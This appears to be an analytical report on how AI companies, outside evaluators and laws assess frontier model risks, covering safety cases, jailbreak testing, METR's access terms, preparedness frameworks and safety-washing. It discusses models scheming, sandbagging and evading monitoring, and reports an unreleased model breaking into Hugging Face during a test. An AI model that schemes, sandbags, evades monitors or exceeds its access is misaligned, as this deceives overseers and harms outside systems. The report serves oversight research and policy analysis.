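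The case for release then rests on the safeguards. OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers that can interrupt an answer while the model is producing it. It also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the safeguards across many requests. Refusal training alone would not be enough. On a set of severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5.

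In this arrangement, a capability evaluation triggers safeguards, so it can be crude. If a quiz overstates the danger, the result is some unnecessary safeguards that frustrate some biologists. But OpenAI also used the argument from inability to conclude that none of the three models had reached "Critical", its highest level. In biology, it relied on three tests that the models did not pass, and in cybersecurity, on Sol's failure to produce a working critical-severity exploit against well-defended software. Those conclusions still depend on how closely the tests match the danger.

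### A safety case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an argument from inability set out in full. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and it covers only use inside the company. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
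2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind supported the second step with the model's results on tests of stealth and situational awareness.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined DeepMind's argument as safety engineers would examine one for an aircraft or a reactor. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini does not reliably show scheming abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks them in deployment.

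DeepMind's tests gave less support to the second claim because the model could have failed them for reasons other than inability. The situational-awareness tests covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests were not fully independent of one another, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. DeepMind had not specified what tools or memory the deployed system would have, and it could not prove that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

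The reviewers also disputed the first step. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update went through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it, so causing the damage took no exceptional stealth. A misaligned model with similar access might therefore cause severe harm with one bad change.

Unlike an accident, sabotage requires hiding an intention. But hiding it for a single change should take much less skill than hiding a long campaign, so the counterexample still weakens DeepMind's premise. How much it does so depends on what "severe harm" means, which the safety case did not define. The reviewers used their own definition, which included any incident costing more than $1 billion, and the CrowdStrike outage exceeded that in British losses alone. In other work, DeepMind has described severe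 harm as harm significant to humanity, and an outage from which the world soon recovered might not qualify. The reviewers' other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, is below even their own financial threshold.

The reviewers' broadest objection was that DeepMind had offered evidence only about the product. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about the process that produced the system and the organisation that runs it. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment" without saying which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model, for what work or under whose supervision. The reviewers argued that when the stakes are this high, tests of a black box's behaviour cannot provide enough assurance by themselves.

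Barrett and colleagues attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind, and they also found much to praise. The main claim was clear and avoided the harder problem of proving that the model is aligned, the tests were thoughtful, and DeepMind had made them public. Few other developers had been so explicit about the structure of their argument or the ways it might fail.

DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they began and could comment on their draft. In the safety case, DeepMind had already acknowledged several weaknesses, including some in human oversight, but maintained that the argument would hold for the near future. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. If it was research, their complaints about missing engineering documents are much weaker. In either case, the connection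 between the tests and deployment is weak.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more generally in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that harm depends on who uses a model, in what setting and against what defences. Examining the model alone, they said, therefore cannot establish whether it is safe. In one of their examples, a phishing email, a request for a colleague to open a document before a deadline is ordinary office correspondence unless the document is malicious, and the model writes the request without access to the document. They concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model.

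CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, makes a similar point by comparing an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. A novice, a trained expert and a state each start with different rungs in place, so the same model can be useless to one and decisive for another.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts. AISI took this to mean that the model could attack at least small networks with weak security, once it had access. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's. The result is alarming for organisations whose networks nobody monitors, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could attack a well-defended one.

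Defenders of capability testing can reply that a real limit on a model's abilities holds in every context. If a model cannot produce a working exploit, a malicious user cannot get one from it, however weak the target's defences are. This reply is logically sound, and it explains why inability was such an attractive argument for the safety of weak models. But the limit shows that a model is safe only if it is very broad. A model that cannot carry out a whole attack may still supply the one step that a particular attacker lacks. The limit must also hold when the model has new tools or help from other models, since these are part of the context too.

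A very weak model can meet those conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer claim that their strongest models meet them for known biological threats, and OpenAI no longer claims this for large-scale hacking. For these models, Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right, and their argument also applies to the safeguards that companies now rely on to argue that the models are safe. A filter inside the product often cannot detect whether someone looking for a software flaw intends to fix it or exploit it. OpenAI therefore vets security professionals who apply for access to models with fewer safeguards. The company then judges the user as well as the model, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor said safety would require.

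## Who ran the tests, and what was done with the results?

Outside evaluators can check a developer's account of its own model, but the developer decides which version they get, how long they have it and often what they may publish. METR's 2026 reports set out many of these terms:

| Subject and date of report | What METR had to work with | Control over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | The final model and a "railfree" version, unedited reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire; the report gives no number of days | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it |
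| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | 10 business days with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview | METR drafted it, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off the final text |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | 10 business days, in which METR used five tasks | Same as for Mythos 5.1 |
| AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | Extensive non-public information | Anthropic could redact it, and METR could disclose that it had |
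| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | An early snapshot, a questionnaire and a researcher interview | Same as for Mythos 5.1 |

Ten business days leaves little time for another round of tests if a surprise appears near the end, because METR needs one to two weeks just to run and check its standard time-horizon tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's information and on earlier trends, and used its own tests to supplement them. That is a sensible use of two weeks, but it makes the outside opinion depend heavily on what the company chose to share.

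The model can also change after the test. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before they appeared in the system card. By then METR had finished its wider assessment of Anthropic, and it referred readers to that assessment for a better-informed view.

OpenAI's right of approval looks like the most worrying term in the table. METR said that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review didn't lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had accepted the same condition in 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

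Companies can also make a limited test sound like a confirmation. METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. In the system card's summary, Anthropic concluded that the model was far from substituting for its researchers, and added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". This is accurate, but a test can produce findings consistent with a claim it did not test.

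METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for these evaluations. It does accept model access and tokens from companies, which it also uses for its own research, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Even so, METR has publicly disagreed with them. METR, which had seen non-public material as well as Anthropic's February 2026 report, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

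### Short tests, late tests and better access

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, whereas GPT-4's testers had had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation helps with large sets of questions, but less when someone has to read through failed runs and work out what went wrong. METR also mentioned the short testing period in its report on o3 that month, and said that more elicitation would probably have raised the model's scores.

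More time at the end of development would not satisfy every evaluator. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to testing only the final version shortly before release. It repeats METR's 2025 point that a model can cause harm inside the company before release, and gives the example of a misaligned model tampering with its successor's training. A late test also cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

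In July, soon after METR had drawn some reassurance from OpenAI's monitoring, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. METR had already cautioned that an ordinary test before release could not show whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, since that would require deep access to the company's systems.

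Both companies have since offered such access. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as its pilot assessors. The pilot has protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

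The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) expresses another doubt. Access makes evidence easier to find, but an evaluator inside the company still needs a definite claim to check and a method for checking it, and someone has to decide in advance what would count against the company. Cotra argues that companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. She adds that when companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

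### How OpenAI turns a result into a decision

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, contains the company's release rules. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

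OpenAI's staff start with automated tests, which they can repeat on many versions of a model. They can follow these with slower work, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or trials with people. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process.

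No score in this process automatically blocks a release. The tests are crude, so some judgement is unavoidable. OpenAI has used it cautiously at times, as when it rated the GPT-5.6 models High in biology without being sure they had reached that level. But the same judgement could also lead it to release a model that should be held back. OpenAI writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides which safeguards are enough. Critics also point to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

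OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI had paused work on Astra and about two weeks of training aimed at deployment. OpenAI also said it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its models. It made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system requires roughly 20% extra computing, samples every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

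Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the result slowed development and led to stronger safeguards for the release. This is the best counterexample to the view that companies run these tests for show, although OpenAI was acting just after a public embarrassment and might have been less careful otherwise.

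The rules have been moving towards safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. These safeguards partly answer the complaint that testing comes too late.

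It is less clear who does the assessing. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Grading the companies from outside

Readers without any access can turn to organisations that grade the companies, but the grades are easy to misread because the graders look at different things.

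AI Lab Watch, a project of the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, comes closest to addressing this report's question. In 2025 he examined companies' published test results and found that they mostly did not support the companies' conclusions. OpenAI, for example, had reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but had not explained why it still thought the model lacked dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it did not publish, which an outsider reading only public documents could not assess.

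SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades companies on risk management, which covers how they identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest at 35%, and OpenAI scored 33%. SaferAI looks for practices that are standard in other dangerous industries, such as stating in advance how much risk is acceptable. It relies heavily on written policies, so a company might score well for promises it later breaks, or badly despite good practices it never wrote down.

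The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, from current harms and information sharing to plans for controlling much more capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. A grade that averages so many subjects is hard to interpret, since a company could raise it by protecting whistleblowers better without improving weak biology tests.

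These grades can help readers decide how much to trust a company's own account of its results, but none of them measures how dangerous a model is. The company with the best grade may also have the most dangerous model, and a careless company with a weak model may deserve an F while posing little risk of catastrophe.

### What the charge of safety-washing means

Safety-washing means presenting tests or general progress as stronger evidence of safety than they are. To support the charge, a critic has to identify the result and the conclusion that the company drew from it or invited others to draw, then show why the result doesn't support that conclusion. The charge doesn't require bad faith, so it may apply to a company that sincerely believes its weak test proves safety. It doesn't apply to a company that publishes a weak test and describes it as weak.

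The term is often traced to *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper in which Ren, Basart and colleagues examined the narrower question of whether safety benchmarks measure something separate from general ability. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a way of summarising many correlated measurements, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about three-quarters of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

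Scores on some well-known benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report better "safety" scores just by training a more capable model. Other benchmarks had weak or negative correlations. On WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the more capable models scored as less safe.

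That last result shows why the paper does not settle the dispute about dangerous-capability evaluations. A test of hazardous knowledge should track general ability, because such knowledge is part of what makes a capable model dangerous. If it did not, we would have reason to doubt the test. But the complaint against companies is that they read too much into a low score, or explain away a high one, as Stein-Perlman argued about o3. A correlation between benchmarks cannot establish that, so one has to read the company's argument.

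Defenders of the safety benchmarks can fairly reply that a property may be worth having even if it improves with general ability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But this doesn't help to show that safety research, rather than larger training runs, produced the improvement.

Defenders of the companies reply that publishing detailed tests gives critics the material they need, while a company that publishes nothing escapes this sort of scrutiny. Some results have also worked against the companies' interests, as with Astra or the precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4. These points are a good answer to the claim that the whole practice is a sham, but they don't address the complaint that a particular result does not support a particular conclusion.

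### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to test a model, report the results, or act on them, and it may impose one of these duties without the others.

| Law or arrangement | Test? | Disclose? | Act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Mainly to the EU's AI Office | Yes, reduce serious risks; companies that sign the code also agree to stop if the risk is unacceptable |
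| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, before use or release | To the public and the state's attorney general | Yes, no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No particular test | To the public and the state | Only as the developer's own published framework provides |
| US federal testing agreements of 2024 | No, voluntary | No | No |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance.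 Companies that sign it agree to set criteria in advance for which risks they will accept, and not to proceed if a model fails them. The companies propose these criteria themselves, so the code's effectiveness depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines them.

California nearly adopted a stricter rule. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. His objection resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of the model. A supporter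 of the bill could answer that the largest models were the most likely to have new dangerous abilities.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Because the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, SB 53 gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

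The US government has tested models mostly by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to models before and after release but no power to block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, later took over this work. CAISI argues that government staff can bring security expertise that companies lack. In 2025, its testers found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session. Their attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testing was useful, but finding flaws in a system is easier than showing that it has none.

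In August 2026 the federal government added a framework for testing models' cyber abilities, which is voluntary, like the earlier agreements. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes a federal framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release, and says that almost nobody knows its contents. The group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, and the government handed over 132 pages, which in Marcus's view revealed the framework only "very partly". When a company says that its model passed a secret standard, nobody outside can tell how much that means, though the standard may still help officials find dangerous models, and some secrecy about cyberattacks is reasonable.
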